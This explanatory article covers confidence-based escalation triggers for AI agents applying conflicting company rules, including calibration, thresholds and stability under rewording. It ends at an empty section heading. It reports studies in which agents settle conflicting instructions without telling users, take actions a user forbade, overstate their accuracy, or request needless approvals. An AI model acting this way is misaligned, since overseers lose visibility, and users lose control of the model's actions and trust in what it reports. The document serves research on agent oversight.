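# How wording, assigned roles and user pushback shift a language model's confidence about conflicting rules

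## What is a confidence-based escalation trigger?

A confidence-based escalation trigger is a rule that has an AI agent decide a case itself when its confidence is high and hand the case to a person when its confidence is low. An agent is a language model that can take actions, such as looking up records, approving payments and issuing refunds. Many agents act for an organization under its written rules. Developers usually put those rules in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before any user message, and the agent then acts by calling software tools. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) starts from this arrangement.

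Expense approval is a typical job. Ramp, which sells expense-management software, runs a "policy agent" that compares each expense with the customer's written policy and sorts it into approve, reject or needs review. Ramp's *How To Build Agents Users Can Trust* reports that the agent fully handles more than 65% of approvals inside Ramp. Ramp's customer help page, *Use Policy Agent for approvals*, says the agent tends to choose review when a policy's wording is ambiguous.

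A standard confidence-based escalation trigger sends work to a person when the agent's confidence falls below a set number. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists low confidence as a standard reason to escalate, along with irreversible actions and spending above a set budget. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026), a draft standard for work that people and agents share, gives an example rule that requires full review when confidence is below 0.70, a spot check between 0.70 and 0.85, and review of at most a sample above that. *Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) defines the trigger formally. The agent estimates the probability $\hat{p}$ that its answer is right and escalates if $\hat{p} < \tau$, where the threshold $\tau$ depends on how bad a mistake would be compared with taking up a person's time.

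All of this assumes that there is a correct answer, but written policies do not always supply one. *PolicyBank* (Choi, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes ambiguities and gaps in such policies as inevitable. Conflicts between rules are especially difficult because each rule may be clear when read alone.

### The hospital gift

Suppose a company's expenses handbook lets managers approve client gifts up to $250. A later anti-bribery policy requires approval from Compliance (the department that checks conduct against the law and company rules) for any gift above $100 to staff of a "public body". A manager asks the agent to approve a $180 gift to a buyer at a hospital. Public money funds the hospital, but a private trust runs it. Neither document states which one prevails.

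The agent is asked whether the manager may approve this gift without Compliance. Its answer, "allowed" or "not allowed", is the verdict. Reaching a verdict involves several other questions that are not stated.

One question is whether the rules conflict at all. If the hospital is not a public body, the anti-bribery policy does not apply to the gift, and the handbook alone determines whether it is allowed. If the hospital is a public body, the documents can still be read as compatible, with the manager approving the spending, Compliance approving the recipient, and the gift needing both approvals. The two rules conflict only if the handbook makes the manager's approval sufficient. A rule conflict is a case in which two rules that both seem to apply prescribe different outcomes and no stated priority determines which governs. Cao (2026), in *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation*, uses a similar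 category, "conflicting clauses", and distinguishes it from rules that depend on a concept the policy never defines. The gift has both problems, since the conflict exists only if an undefined term covers the hospital.

It may also be unclear which rule governs. Lawyers have default priorities for this, and *Policy-Adaptable Methods For Resolving Normative Conflicts Through Argumentation and Graph Colouring* (2025) lists three: the later rule beats the earlier, the higher authority beats the lower, and the specific beats the general. The anti-bribery policy is later and arguably more specific. But suppose the board adopted the handbook, while a department head issued the anti-bribery policy. Then the handbook has priority by authority and the anti-bribery policy has priority by date. *XAI-LAW* (2026), which describes a system that encodes court rulings as logic programs, reports the same conflict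 between two real rulings, one more recent and the other from a higher court. The  program flags the pair as a contradiction.

The model's confidence depends on which of these questions it answers. Suppose it assigns a 60% probability to the hospital being a public body and, if it is, a 95% probability to the anti-bribery policy governing. The probability that the gift needs Compliance is then 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.57. With these beliefs and a threshold of 80%, an agent will act if it reports its confidence about which rule governs (95%) but escalate if it reports its confidence about the verdict (57%).

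A trigger that looks only for low confidence will miss a case where the model is 95% sure that two rules conflict, even though that is an excellent reason to involve a person. Shahid and colleagues ask for a protocol that separately records low confidence and principled refusals to decide, which seems right. *LoMASA* (2026), a design for an agent that prepares sales quotes, partly does this. It asks the model both what to do and whether to escalate, and passes the case to a slower second stage if confidence in either answer falls below the threshold. None of this helps if the model settles the conflict without mentioning it, as *Silent Arbitration* (2026) documents for clashing instructions.

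### Where the number comes from

Verbalized confidence is the simplest signal: ask. The standard prompt in *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) shows the model the question and its own full answer, then requests a score from 0 to 100. This works with any model, including one that a company can reach only over the internet. Ramp does not trust it. Its engineers compare the score to a number off the top of someone's head, and complain that models readily offer 70–80% and then offer the same figure almost every time. Hence Ramp's categories. (A "needs review" category is still a confidence trigger, though. The threshold has just moved inside the model, where nobody can read it off.)

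Token probability avoids asking. A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one, and it assigns a probability to each candidate for the next. If the prompt ends in a multiple-choice question with single-token options, the probabilities of those options can serve as the confidence. *LoMASA* rescales them:

$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/T)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/T)}$$

Here $z_i$ is the logarithm of the probability of option $i$, and $T$ is a "temperature" that the developers fit to examples with known answers. Suppose the model assigns a probability of 0.8 to "not allowed" and 0.2 to "allowed". Setting $T = 1$ leaves these probabilities unchanged, but $T = 2$ changes them to about 0.67 and 0.33. With a threshold of 75%, the agent would then escalate the gift because 0.67 is below the threshold.

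To measure P(True), a developer shows the model a question and its own answer, asks whether the answer is true or false, and reads the probability of the token for "true". *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same name for a variant that leaves out the answer and asks whether the model can answer the question correctly. Any reported P(True) value should therefore include the prompt used to obtain it.

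Measuring confidence by agreement across repeated samples takes more computing, because each score requires several full answers. If a prompt is run ten times and seven runs end in "not allowed", confidence in that answer is 0.7. This score measures consistency, which can be misleading, since a model that misreads "public body" the same way every time will score 1.0.

Finally, developers who have access to a model's internals can train a small classifier, often called a probe, to predict whether the model's answer will be right, using the numbers the model computes while it processes the text. A trained probe takes very little compute to run, less than producing a single token by Yang and colleagues' estimate, but training it requires labelled examples.

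These signals are not interchangeable. Yang and colleagues compared several of them on three fairly small open models, using factual, mathematical and exam questions, and asked each model for its chance of answering correctly. They scored each signal by the average squared gap between confidence and actual success rate, so lower is better. On one set of hard factual questions, verbalized confidence scored 0.19 for gpt-oss-20b but 0.47 for Qwen3-8B, which is worse than the 0.31 that random numbers would get. Some designs combine signals. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), on content moderation, feeds verbalized confidence, a flag for gaps in the policy and other inputs into a second model that decides whether to trust the verdict.

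### Calibration

Calibration is agreement between confidence and accuracy. Of the answers to which a model gives 80% confidence, 80% should be right.

Suppose an agent has handled 100 gift requests and somebody has checked them all. It reported 90% confidence on 60 of them and got 48 (80%) right, so it was overconfident by ten points. It reported 60% confidence on the other 40 and got 26 (65%) right, so it was underconfident by five points. Weighting each gap by the size of its group gives the expected calibration error, 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 5 = 8 points. The gap between average confidence (78%) and average accuracy (74%) is only four points, which understates how poorly calibrated the agent is.

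Errors do cancel this way in practice. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred from GPT-5-mini's escalation behavior that its estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, against a true 78%, but under individual conditions the estimate ranged from 38 points too low to 27 points too high. Most of the eight models in their study tended to be overconfident. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, found the same tendency in 11 models, mostly from 2024 and 2025, whose stated confidence averaged 88% and accuracy 79%. The models were underconfident on the easiest questions and most overconfident on hard ones, which makes a trigger less reliable on the cases it is meant to catch.

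The trigger also needs confidence to be higher on right answers than on wrong ones, which good calibration does not guarantee. A model that is right 79% of the time and reports 79% confidence on every case is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence is useless for deciding which cases to escalate. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) shows that a signal can have one property without the other. A probe and the model's stated confidence separated right forecasts from wrong ones about equally well, but forecasts stated at 93% came true only 70% of the time, while the probe's figures stayed close to the real rates. A developer could compensate for the inflated stated figures by moving the threshold, but this would not help if the signal failed to distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

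### Confounds

A confound, as the word applies here, is anything other than the merits of the case that moves the verdict or the confidence. Four of them matter for the gift:

- Paraphrase: the anti-bribery policy could demand "approval from Compliance" or "sign-off by the Compliance team".
- Option order: the prompt could offer "allowed" before "not allowed", or after it.
- Role: the system prompt could cast the model as a compliance officer or as an assistant to the sales team.
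- The user's view: the manager could add, "I'm fairly sure this one is fine."

None of these affects the price of the gift, who runs the hospital, or what the two rules require. An agent that applied the rules only to the facts of the case would reach the same verdict with the same confidence each time.

If someone rewrites "public body" as "government agency", the meaning changes, and perhaps the verdict should too. A manager who attaches the trust's founding charter has supplied evidence rather than an opinion. Role is the hardest case because it can carry real authority. An agent acting for Compliance might be entitled to grant the approval, but its job title doesn't affect whether the hospital is a public body.

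In *DRIP-R*, Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues (2026) had four models handle 400 simulated return requests built around ambiguities in Amazon's published return policy. In all four models, agents with a "direct" persona refused refunds more often than agents with a "very helpful" one, though the association was modest. A company that asks for a very helpful agent may be asking for generous decisions, but the return policy was the same for both personas. Outcomes also varied when the same model repeated the same scenario, matching between 29% and 70% of the time, depending on the model. A different decision under a new persona therefore means little unless we know how often the decision changes when the persona stays the same.

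### What "correct" means for an interpretive question

Calibration can't begin until someone can mark the verdicts right or wrong. A receipt settles whether the gift cost $180, but it is harder to establish whether the hospital is a public body.

Part of the difficulty comes from ambiguous or vague wording. In *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs*, Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour (2026) distinguish ambiguity, where a term has several separate meanings, from vagueness, where one meaning has unclear boundaries. "Public body" is both. It could mean a body that the state funds or one that it runs, and if it means state-funded, it is unclear how much public money is enough.

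The remaining difficulty is deciding what an interpreter should look for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Interpretation* reports no consensus on whether legal interpretation seeks the linguistic meaning of a text, its contribution to the content of the law, or the best resolution of a dispute. The correct method depends on which of these is the goal. In the gift example, a reader who goes by the ordinary meaning of the words might say that a private trust is not a public body, while one who goes by the purpose of an anti-bribery rule might well send the gift to Compliance because the buyer spends public money.

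Cao examined the airline rules in τ²-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents. The rules let passengers on the cheapest fare upgrade their cabin and let passengers on better fares change flights, but they don't specify whether a passenger may upgrade in order to change flights. In a later release, the maintainers permitted this in one task and refused it in another, editing each task's instructions but leaving the policy unchanged. Borkakoty and colleagues tested four models on return requests with seven possible outcomes, and all four agreed in only 4.2% of scenarios. Two human annotators who marked the plausible outcomes for ten of the tasks also disagreed substantially, so model error cannot fully explain the disagreement.

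One response is to change the target that confidence is measured against. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, argue that where experts really do disagree, confidence should match the spread of their judgments. If seven compliance officers in ten would call the hospital a public body, 70% is the right confidence and 99% is too high, even though the majority answer is the same in both cases. In a small artificial dataset where a middle group of points had a 70/30 split in its labels, a standard correction tuned to the majority label cut the calibration error measured against that label from 3.25% to 1.11%, but raised the error measured against the full spread of labels from 6.26% to 9.64%.

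A company, unlike philosophers of law, can settle how a rule applies by letting someone decide. If the head of Compliance decides that the hospital is a public body, then for that company it is one. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju use a similar standard, counting a prediction as correct when it matches the recorded human decision. This is probably the most workable standard for an escalation trigger, since the practical question is whether the person who receives the case would have decided the same way. But it makes the right answer depend on who is on duty, and where two officers would disagree, there is again a spread of judgments.

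A company that wants to know whether its agent's "80% sure" is reliable for cases like the hospital gift would also need a file of past rulings on such cases to check it against. Most methods for estimating confidence come from tasks with a clear right answer, and *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis* (2026) warns that they do not carry over directly to questions on which people differ.

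## When does a shift in confidence change the decision to escalate?

Even if a company has such a file of past rulings, and the agent's confidence figures prove accurate when checked against it, the company still has to choose a threshold for escalation. That choice matters because a shift in confidence changes the decision only if it crosses the threshold.

Let $c_{\text{ask}}$ be the cost of asking a person, mostly their time, and $c_{\text{error}}$ the cost of a wrong action. If the agent is right with probability $p$, acting costs $(1-p)\,c_{\text{error}}$ on average, while escalating always costs $c_{\text{ask}}$. Escalating is cheaper when $c_{\text{ask}} < (1-p)\,c_{\text{error}}$, which rearranges to

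$$p < \tau = 1 - \frac{c_{\text{ask}}}{c_{\text{error}}}$$

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that only one confidence threshold minimizes expected cost, provided the agent's confidence equals its true chance of being right. The threshold is 0.75 if an error costs four times as much as a referral, 0.90 if it costs ten times as much, and 0.98 if it costs fifty times as much.

This formula assumes the person is always right. Shaikh (2026), in *Knowing When to Ask for Help*, studies a small model that hands work to a stronger one, and adapts the formula to an expert who is right with probability $q$. Ignoring computing costs, the threshold becomes $q - c_{\text{ask}}/c_{\text{error}}$. With an expert who is right 90% of the time and the same four-to-one costs, it drops to 0.65. This still overstates the value of asking, because it assumes the expert is equally accurate on every case. In Shaikh's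 test on programming tasks, the larger model also failed 43 of the 97 tasks that the smaller one had failed. The same may well happen with rule conflicts, since a conflict that confuses the agent can also confuse Compliance.

*LoMASA* sets its thresholds from a target error rate instead of from how bad each outcome would be. It uses the smallest threshold at which no more than 10% of the accepted decisions in a validation set are wrong, which is 0.739 for the first-stage choice of action. The 10% limit applies to the average, so decisions near the threshold can be wrong much more often. If the confidence is accurate, a decision just above 0.739 is wrong about 26% of the time.

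If the agent's confidence is always ten points too high, a threshold of 0.75 makes it escalate only when its true chance of being right is below 0.65. A request with a true chance of 0.70 should go to a person, because the expected loss from acting is 0.30 × 4 = 1.2 referrals, more than the 1 from escalating, but the agent reports 0.80 and acts. A constant bias of $\mu$ moves the effective threshold from $\tau$ to $\tau - \mu$, and expected loss grows with the size of the bias in either direction. Raising the threshold to 0.85 corrects a constant ten-point bias, but no single threshold corrects a bias that depends on how the request is phrased.

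### One case, many wordings

As an invented example, suppose a request can be worded in many ways that mean the same thing, and the agent's confidence across these wordings is normally distributed with a mean of 0.82 and a standard deviation of 0.06. The agent escalates when its confidence is below 0.75. That threshold is 0.07/0.06 ≈ 1.17 standard deviations below the mean, so about 12% of the wordings trigger escalation. If two employees each pick a wording at random, the chance that only one of them triggers escalation is 2 × 0.12 × 0.88, or about 21%.

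Moving the mean while keeping the spread at 0.06 gives:

| Mean confidence | Wordings that escalate | Two wordings lead to different actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 99% | 1% |
| 0.70 | 80% | 32% |
| 0.76 | 43% | 49% |
| 0.82 | 12% | 21% |
| 0.88 | 2% | 3% |

At a mean confidence of 0.76, differences in wording make the decision to escalate almost as arbitrary as a coin toss. The decision is least stable near the threshold, and those borderline cases are the ones a company installs a trigger to sort out. The 0.06 is made up but plausible. In *Calibration Is Not Enough*, Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026) found average standard deviations from about 0.01 to 0.11 across reworded instructions on two sets of factual questions, depending on the confidence method.

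Flips between acting and asking near the threshold do little harm only if the agent's average confidence is close to its true chance of being right. If the true chance is 0.76, acting has an expected loss of 0.24 × 4 = 0.96 referrals and asking has a loss of 1, so the choice hardly matters. If the true chance is 0.50, every wording that gets the agent to act raises the expected loss from 1 referral to 2. Shaikh proves more generally that, at the threshold that minimizes expected loss, the expected extra loss is at most the loss from an error multiplied by the average gap between the agent's estimate and the best estimate its evidence allows.

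Expected cost also leaves out things a company may care about. Two employees who word the same request differently can be treated differently, and an employee can reword a request and try again. At a mean of 0.70, 80% of wordings lead to escalation, but someone who submits three wordings picked at random has a 49% chance that at least one avoids review.

### A two-sided test of stability

The decision to escalate should change when the meaning of the input changes, but not when only its form does. Stability alone is not enough, because a trigger that escalates everything never changes its decision and is useless.

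Weng, Feng and Xie (2026), in *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?*, built a test like this for models that judge whether an agent's behavior complied with a written safety policy. They reword the policy without changing what it requires and count the verdicts that change. A judge that ignored the policy would pass this check, but it would fail their second one, in which they swap a strict policy for a lenient one and check that verdicts move from "unsafe" toward "safe".

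The same test works for an escalation trigger, with "act" and "escalate" replacing the verdicts. For the hospital gift, paraphrasing the approval rule should change nothing. Raising the anti-bribery limit from $100 to $200 should lead an agent that had been escalating the conflict to stop, because a $180 gift then falls under the handbook alone.

For the first half of the test, Weng and colleagues use the excess flip rate:

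$$\Delta_{\text{flip}} = P_{\text{flip}} - P_{\text{rerun}}$$

$P_{\text{flip}}$ is the share of cases in which the verdict changes after a rewording. $P_{\text{rerun}}$, the rerun noise, is how often the verdict changes when the identical prompt runs again. It has to be subtracted because hosted models can give different answers to the same prompt even at temperature zero, the setting meant to remove randomness. Weng and colleagues measured rerun noise by running each original prompt three times and counting the share of pairs that disagreed. For GPT-5.4-mini, rerun noise was 6.8% and rewordings changed 7–9% of verdicts. Without the subtraction, it would have looked like the least stable of the four main judges, but the excess over rerun noise was only 1.1%, too small to distinguish from zero.

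Subtracting rerun noise isolates the effect of the wording, but the noise can still do harm. An employee whose request gets a different answer on a different day is affected whether the phrasing or the noise caused the change, so a company deciding whether to deploy an agent should also look at the raw rate, which includes the noise.

### Calibrated but unstable

Good calibration cannot replace this test, because calibration is an average over many cases. *Right Decisions from Wrong Predictions* (2020) points out that, for probability forecasts in general, calibration guarantees nothing about any individual forecast, and that it is often impossible to get every individual probability right from a finite amount of data.

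In an invented extreme case, an agent handles the same 200 requests under wording A and again under wording B. It gives each request the same verdict both times, and always reports either 90% or 70% confidence.

| | 90% under wording B | 70% under wording B |
|---|---|---|
| **90% under wording A** | 45 right, 5 wrong | 45 right, 5 wrong |
| **70% under wording A** | 45 right, 5 wrong | 25 right, 25 wrong |

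Under wording A, the agent is right on 90 of the 100 requests where it reports 90%, and on 70 of the 100 where it reports 70%. Under wording B the totals are the same. Its calibration is perfect both times. Yet with a threshold of 75%, half of the requests get different treatment under the two wordings. The company's bill doesn't reveal the problem either, since both wordings produce 100 referrals and let 10 errors through. Only a comparison of the same requests under both wordings exposes it. (The comparison also turns up something useful. The 50 requests that scored 70% both times are right only half the time.)

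A well-calibrated confidence score can also fail the other side of the test, by staying the same when the answer changes. Xia and colleagues simulated a score that depends only on how hard the question is, not on the answer. It was almost perfectly calibrated, and it scored 0.83 at separating right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But it gave contradictory answers to the same question identical confidence, so in the gift example it would rate "allowed" and "not allowed" equally. Shaikh recommends minimizing the average squared gap between confidence and outcome, which penalizes a score for ignoring available information as well as for poor calibration.

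### The thresholds models actually apply

So far we have assumed that a company picks the threshold. But when the model chooses whether to escalate, it has its own threshold, which DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju set out to measure.

The researchers gave eight models cases from records of human decisions: whether a guest kept or canceled a hotel booking, whether a lender approved a loan, whether crowd-workers labelled a Wikipedia comment toxic, and which of two films a viewer rated higher. In the first turn, the model read a case and a hint about how predictable such cases are, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700, then predicted the decision. In the second turn, the model saw its prediction and chose to implement it or escalate. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the escalation rate to the accuracy stated in the hint. The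 model's implicit threshold is the accuracy at which that line crosses 50% escalation.

| Model | Implicit threshold |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

A threshold over 100% means that the fitted line stays above 50% escalation even at perfect accuracy. Nobody had told the models how harmful an error would be, so none of these values is wrong in itself. But a company that replaced GPT-5-nano with GPT-5-mini, without changing its policy or prompt, would lower its effective threshold by 38 percentage points. Larger models did not consistently have higher or lower thresholds than smaller ones.

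The researchers inferred each model's estimate of its own accuracy by removing the hint and calculating which stated accuracy would have produced the resulting escalation rate. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Average self-estimates ranged from 76% to 97%, while true averages ranged from 75% to 80%. An overconfident model was not necessarily reckless, since Mixtral 8x7B had the highest self-estimate and still escalated very readily. These inferences depend on the same curve relating a model's accuracy estimate to its escalation rate with and without a hint.

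DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to move two of the models to a threshold of 75%, the right one for a four-to-one cost ratio. They counted a decision as correct if the model escalated when the hinted accuracy was below 75% and acted when it was above.

| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Stating the cost ratio | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning | 61.9% | 73.2% |
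| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Stating the cost barely helped Qwen3.5-9B unless the model also reasoned at length before deciding. Reasoning alone didn't help either, because the model escalated less even though its predictions improved.

Fine-tuning, which means further training on examples, worked far better. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked answers that take the accuracy from the hint, calculate the expected loss from acting, and compare it with the loss from a referral. The model then chose correctly at least 98% of the time on every dataset, including the film ratings, which it had never trained on. But without the hint, it made up an accuracy, usually between 75% and 85%, and calculated correctly from that number. At the four-to-one ratio, it was then right only 48–68% of the time. Rule conflicts normally come with no hint, so this kind of training would teach the arithmetic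 but not provide the accuracy it requires.

A side experiment comes closer to questions without a settled answer. Six of the models predicted whom people would want a self-driving car to save in an unavoidable crash. They escalated 68–98% of these cases with the hint and about as often without it. This is mildly encouraging, but a crash dilemma is more obviously contentious than a $180 gift, which looks like routine paperwork.

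### Does confidence drive the decision?

The escalation curves show that models respond to accuracy figures they are given. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a model's internal confidence causes it to hold back.

GPT-4o first answered 1,000 factual multiple-choice questions, and its confidence in each answer was measured by the answer's token probability, rescaled to match accuracy. It then faced the same questions with an option to abstain. The earlier confidence predicted abstention far better than the question's difficulty or subject did. GPT-4o abstained half the time at a confidence of about 77%, but this was not a sharp cutoff, since ten more points of confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by only about 12 points.

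To test causation, the researchers used Gemma 3 27B, whose internal activity they could edit. They averaged that activity over 25 high-confidence questions and over 25 low-confidence ones, took the difference, and added or subtracted it while the model worked on 500 new questions. The model abstained on 66.5% of questions when pushed toward low confidence and on 7.0% when pushed toward high confidence. Between these conditions, accuracy on the questions it answered fell from 59.2% to 53.7%. The researchers estimated that about two-thirds of the effect came from changes in confidence and about a quarter from changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

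This is good evidence that whatever changes a model's internal confidence can also change its decision to hold back. But a model may not apply the threshold it is given. Kumaran and colleagues told GPT-4o to seek advice whenever its confidence fell below a stated threshold. When the threshold was only about 46%, the model still sought advice half the time at 80% confidence. The same instruction barely worked on Gemma. With the threshold set at 100%, only 13 of 20 paraphrases of the instruction got Gemma to abstain more than 80% of the time. The wording of the threshold instruction is therefore a source of instability, as is the wording of the case.

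Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, found that models responded even less to instructions. A right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing, and the penalty for a wrong answer ranged from 0.1 to 100 points. At a penalty of 10, a model should answer only if it is at least 91% confident. The models still answered nearly every question, and their stated confidence hardly changed. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju had more success with stating the stakes, probably because their hint supplied the accuracy, so the model only had to do a calculation. The two causal claims are compatible, because confidence can determine which questions a model skips even if the stakes have almost no effect on how many it skips.

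Wang and colleagues then applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence themselves, instead of letting the models decide. On the hardest exam, average scores at penalties of 10 or more improved for all ten models. This result favors applying the threshold in ordinary code.

A confidence threshold written in code is useful only if the model's confidence differs between right and wrong decisions. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 400 invented healthcare episodes, counting a missed escalation as five times worse than an unnecessary one. Average stated confidence was between 0.83 and 0.95 and barely differed between right and wrong decisions. When the researchers tuned a threshold on confidence alone, the best setting they found changed no decisions. Performance dropped especially sharply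 when information conflicted. The strongest model chose an acceptable action in 97% of straightforward episodes but 78% of those with conflicting information, and a smaller one fell from 91% to 12%. A single author decided which actions were acceptable. The conflicts were between pieces of evidence, not rules, though they are closer to rule conflicts than trivia questions are.

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, offers a possible reason why stated confidence separates right answers from wrong ones so poorly. Models answered a question, rated their confidence, and were told only afterwards that they could withhold the answer. In most comparisons, the rating was a better predictor of whether the model would stand by its answer than of whether the answer was right. Token probabilities did not reliably show this difference. If this holds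 for policy questions, an escalation trigger based on stated confidence partly reproduces the model's existing inclination to act, which the trigger was supposed to check.

A single sentence in the system prompt can also change how often a model requests human approval. In *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026), two models first worked under a prompt that said only that some actions need approval. The researchers replaced this with a sentence saying that approval is needed only when the rules or the user's request require it. Unnecessary requests fell from 278 to 112 in 1,920 episodes, while requests about actions that did need approval fell only from 1,030 to 1,015. The new sentence made the instruction more precise rather than paraphrasing it, so the agents were right to make fewer unnecessary requests and nearly as many necessary ones.

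### Confidently wrong

The instability described above affects only cases where confidence is near the threshold. When the agent is wrong but highly confident, the case isn't escalated. Shaikh simulated this by taking a growing share of the cases the agent would get wrong and giving them the same signals as cases it would get right. As that share rose from zero to 30%, accuracy fell from 95.2% to 85.7%. The escalation rate also fell, from 47% to 37%, even though the agent needed more help, so the drop would look like progress to someone tracking only referrals.

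Moving the threshold can't fix this without also sending many good decisions to a person, because confidence no longer distinguishes good decisions from bad ones. An overlooked rule conflict could produce the same high confidence. For example, an agent that reads the expenses handbook but never considers the anti-bribery policy has no conflict in view to make it less confident.

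## Do models notice and report that two rules conflict?

An agent can also miss the conflict over the hospital gift even when it has both documents, if it assumes without comment that the handbook governs. High confidence in "allowed" may be fair for the question it answered, since the handbook plainly allows a $180 gift. This problem comes before any effect of wording, role or pushback, and a confidence trigger won't catch it because a conflict the model missed doesn't lower its confidence.

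### Two personas at once

*Silent Arbitration* tested how five small to mid-sized models handle conflicting instructions. Each system prompt assigned the model two opposing personas with equal authority and no rule for choosing between them. The eight pairs included a buyer and a seller, a risk-taker and a risk-avoider, and a Kantian and a utilitarian. Each pair came with 20 ordinary tasks, such as advising whether to bet a day's income on a horse race. The researchers also asked each model directly whether the two personas were compatible, and had another model label all the answers.

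| | Direct question | Ordinary task |
|---|---|---|
| States that the personas are incompatible | 33% | 7% |
| Mentions only a tension | 63% | 43% |
| Mentions no conflict | 4% | 50% |

Models mentioned the conflict in 96% of answers to the direct question, but in only half of their task answers. All five models showed this gap, which was largest for Llama 3.1 8B. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was the most likely to mention the conflict unprompted.

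The 96% is generous, though, because it includes answers that raised a tension only to dismiss it, and a question about compatibility tends to prompt such answers. The prompts also told the models to answer as a single person, which discourages them from stepping out of character to comment on their instructions.

Of the task answers, 45% took one persona's side, 30% blended the two, and 23% answered from each in turn. Only 2% declined to answer or asked which persona to follow, the closest any came to escalation. Overall, the one-sided answers split almost evenly between the first and second personas in the researchers' list, but individual pairs were lopsided. The buyer beat the seller by 34 percentage points, and a plain-speaking explainer almost always beat a quantitative analyst.

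Even the blended answers often leaned toward one persona. The judge model rated 35% of them as off the midpoint between the two personas and a second judge model rated 54% that way, so the exact share is uncertain. An answer that appears to weigh both rules may still have favored one.

### Framing, paraphrase and order

The researchers wrote the double assignment in three ways. One prompt said "You are both" and named the two personas, one described each persona in turn, and one merged their traits without naming either. To compare the resulting mixes of one-sided, blended and other answers, they used total variation distance:

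$$\text{TVD}(p,q) = \frac{1}{2}\sum_k |p_k - q_k|$$

Here $p_k$ and $q_k$ are the shares of answers of type $k$ under two prompts. If one prompt gives 50% one-sided, 30% blended and 20% separate answers, and another gives 30%, 30% and 40%, the distance is half of (0.20 + 0 + 0.20), or 0.20. The distance ranges from 0, when the two mixes are identical, to 1, when they share no answer types.

The average distance between the three framings was 0.283, compared with 0.032 between paraphrases of the first framing. Describing the personas in turn produced more answers that kept them separate, while merging their traits produced more one-sided answers. The paraphrases changed only the joining phrase (for example, "as well as" in place of "both … and"). The low figure shows that such small changes have little effect on models' answers, but it provides little evidence about the effect of an ordinary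 redraft of a policy.

The order of the personas had little effect on average. Among answers that leaned toward one persona, 52.5% favored the one listed first. But order had larger effects on some pairs, which partly canceled out because they went in opposite directions. On a scale from −2 to +2, putting the seller before the buyer moved answers 0.83 points toward the seller, while putting the utilitarian before the Kantian moved them 0.30 points toward the Kantian.

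### Recognizing a conflict without reporting it

Conflicts between personas are vague, so a model might reasonably think it can follow both. *ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used constraints that cannot both be met, such as requiring an email to have exactly five sentences and at least ten. The researchers added contradictory constraints to 100 detailed requests, and annotators revised or removed any that were debatable.

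The stronger models did well when asked whether a request contained a conflict. Their F1 scores, which combine recall (the share of real conflicts a model finds) and precision (the share of reported conflicts that are real), were 91.5% for DeepSeek-R1, 87.3% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet and 84.9% for GPT-4o. A model that always answered "yes" would score about 67%. Conflicts between different kinds of constraint were harder to detect. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 93% when both constraints were of the same kind, such as two lengths, but 75% when a required phrase conflicted with another kind of constraint, such as a required style.

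He and colleagues then gave models the conflicting requests as ordinary tasks. When a request contained one or two conflicts, GPT-4o wrote the text without comment 97.5% of the time. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mentioned the conflict most often, but in only 45% of cases, asking for clarification in 36% and stating its own resolution in 9%. DeepSeek-R1 was the best at detecting conflicts but usually didn't mention them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet mentioned conflicts in 32% of requests with one or two and 64% of those with five or six. Models also tended to follow whichever constraint came later in the request.

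These models date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may disclose more conflicts. Still, the gap appeared in models that could clearly detect them, so better detection alone may not close it.

### Agents that act without explaining

Pandey (2026), in *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, used a setup closer to company rules. Three open models received a stored note about the user and a procedure file from the developer, with no indication of which took priority. In one scenario, according to the note, the user deploys software to an old server, but the procedure required a new one. The models were asked only to start the deployment.

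Across 1,383 runs, the agents said nothing about the contradiction 89% of the time. They stopped to ask in about 6% of runs, and in another 5% they went ahead but mentioned the problem. In 876 of the 887 runs where an agent acted by calling a tool, it wrote no accompanying text. This is partly because a tool call contains a command and its settings, with no natural place for a remark, but the user is still not told about the contradiction.

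One model, GPT-OSS-20B, accounted for nearly all the requests for clarification. When Pandey added a sentence giving the procedure file absolute precedence, those requests fell from 31 to 11. Some drop was appropriate because the model now had a stated priority to follow. But when the user's note forbade an action that the procedure required, such as deleting an account, the model took the forbidden action in 28% of runs without the sentence and 90% with it. A company that writes a general priority rule to settle routine conflicts may therefore also settle conflicts that it would have wanted a person to see.

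### Conflicts in real policy libraries

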